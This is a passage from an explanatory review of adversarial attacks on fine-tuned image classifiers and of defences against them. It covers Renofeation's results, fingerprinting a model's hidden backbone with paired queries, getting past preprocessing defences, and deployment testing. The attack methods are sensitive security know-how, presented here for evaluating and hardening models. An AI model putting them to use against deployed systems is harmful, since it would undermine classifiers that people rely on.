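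These defences tend to protect against only some kinds of change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50s better at handling structural changes to pictures but not changes in colour. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training on blurred or noisy pictures helped with similar damage but not with other kinds. Both studies dealt mostly with ordinary damage rather than deliberate attacks, and an attacker would look for whatever the training had left out.

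### Copying the features but not the weights

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) takes the opposite approach to Gen-AF and discards the public weights. The developer starts with a network of the same architecture but random weights, and trains it to classify the target pictures correctly while keeping its features at several layers similar to the public network's features for the same pictures. The new network can thus acquire much of what the public one learned without inheriting its weights.

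Two further steps stop the copy from becoming too exact. Dropout switches off a random 10% of the feature channels during training, so the network cannot match every detail. Near the end of training, the developer saves the weights every 500 steps and averages the saved versions.

The team tested Renofeation on datasets of dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. They used Rezaei and Liu's attack, which drives one of the public network's final features to a huge value, but limited how much it could change the picture. The success rate is measured only on pictures that the classifier got right before the attack. The table gives ResNet-18 averages over the five datasets. "Feature matching" in the third row means fine-tuning from the public weights while keeping the features similar to the public network's.

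| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen backbone | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Feature matching | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Feature matching with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Feature matching from random weights | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Training from scratch | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Starting from random weights, with the same training goal, cut the attack success rate from 74.3% to 31.8%, which is further evidence that inherited weights help attacks transfer. Dropout and averaging prevented most of the attacks that still succeeded. Models trained with Renofeation were almost as resistant as models trained from scratch and about as accurate as models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Results were similar for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network.

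Renofeation did worse on dogs than its average suggests, scoring 78.1% compared with 84.4% for feature matching. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the public weights already suit them unusually well. Renofeation's average fell to 72.7% with only a third of the training pictures, compared with 75.4% for feature matching and 39.2% for training from scratch. It also needed several times as many training steps as fine-tuning.

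The attack's strength is hard to judge. The paper gives a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would allow changes of 102 out of 255 brightness levels. Noise that large would spoil almost any picture, but the networks trained from scratch lost only about 6% of their correct answers, so the actual changes were probably much smaller. These success rates are therefore not comparable with those at 8/255 or 10/255.

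More importantly, the attacker always used the original public network. Someone who knew about Renofeation could use it to train a surrogate on their own pictures, or attack the earlier layers whose features the new network had learned to copy. Chin and colleagues tested neither attack. They present Renofeation as a defence against attackers who lack the finished model, and it may be no better than ordinary training against a direct attack on that model. They acknowledge that the comparison with adversarial training is slightly unfair, because only Renofeation assumes that the attack comes from the public weights.

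### Hiding the backbone and changing the input

A developer can keep secret which weights they used. This makes an attack harder, as Musso and colleagues' tests with the wrong backbone showed. But with the more effective of the two wrong backbones, more than half of the attacks on their CLIP detector still succeeded, and an attacker may be able to find out which backbone the developer used.

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes how an attacker can identify a target's backbone using only the class that the target predicts. The attacker collects public backbones that the developer might have used. For each backbone, they take some ordinary pictures and pair each with a second image made to produce the same features in that backbone. They then submit the pairs to the target. If the target uses that backbone, it should usually predict the same class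 for both images in a pair. Otherwise, the predictions should match only by chance.

A few queries can be enough. If answers match by chance one time in ten and the attacker submits 20 pairs, the probability that at least ten pairs match by chance is about seven in a million. This calculation is most realistic for a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning changes the features, so fewer pairs would match and the attacker would need more.

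An attacker who cannot identify the backbone can still use adversarially trained surrogates, because attacks made on them transfer to many architectures. The attacker can also make versions of a picture on several surrogates and try each one, as in Mamede and colleagues' deepfake tests. Keeping the backbone secret is therefore most useful when the number of queries is also limited.

The developer can also blur, compress, resize or slightly rotate every picture before classifying it, to try to destroy the faint perturbation. This can work against an attacker who doesn't expect it. An attacker who does can include the same processing when computing the attack, or look for a perturbation that survives many kinds of processing, as the CW-EOT attack on the deepfake detectors did.

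Some defences make it hard to calculate a useful attack direction but leave the model's weakness in place. *Defense That Attacks* notes that attackers have repeatedly got around such defences by adapting their methods, and cites examples from 2018 and 2024. A developer who adds a processing step as a defence therefore needs to test it with an attack that accounts for that step.

A developer can mix backbones by combining the predictions of several classifiers built on different public weights. An attack made for one backbone then has to fool enough of the others to change the final prediction. This should help most when attacks rarely transfer between the backbones, as with attacks made on CLIP or Swin and tried on DINOv2. But an attacker who knows the mixture can compute one perturbation against all the public backbones. The developer also has to run every network on every picture and may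 lose accuracy if one is weak.

### What to measure before deployment

The first test should use the exact weight file the developer downloaded and several attacks that target different layers. A model that resists one attack may fail badly against another, as the fully fine-tuned DINO models did with PAP and DTA. The success rate should exclude pictures that the model already got wrong before the attack. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from knowing the weights.

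The developer should then attack the finished model directly with AutoAttack. If the model uses a defence such as DTA training or Renofeation, they should also train a second model by the same method, with different pictures and starting weights, and use it as a surrogate. This most closely simulates an attacker who knows the defence but doesn't have the model. The surrogates should also include at least one adversarially trained public network.

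Accuracy at a single attack limit is not enough to judge a defence. Ngnawé and colleagues propose averaging accuracy over all limits from zero to the largest one of interest. For a ResNet-50 classifying dogs, raising the limit during training lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 19.8% to 15.9% but raised this average from 37.7% to 41.1%. The average suits a developer who expects attacks of many sizes, but accuracy at the full limit matters more if attackers can use it every time.

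A developer needs to compare all these figures with those of an undefended model, using their own data. Robust pre-training lowered clean accuracy by about six points on average but by 19 on cars, a loss that someone building a car classifier could not have predicted from published averages. Testing several saved versions of the model also helps, because Ban and Dong found that longer fine-tuning could raise clean accuracy while making a network much easier to attack.

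Before choosing a backbone, the developer can compare its sensitivity on the source data with its sensitivity on a few hundred unlabelled target pictures. A large rise, like the one from 1.27 to 53.2 for the ImageNet backbone, is a reason not to freeze the backbone. Visible patterns need a separate test, using patches and overlays such as the yellow disc and the chain-link mesh, because training against faint changes does not protect against them. If an overlay skews the predictions, adding target pictures with that pattern to every class may correct the skew.
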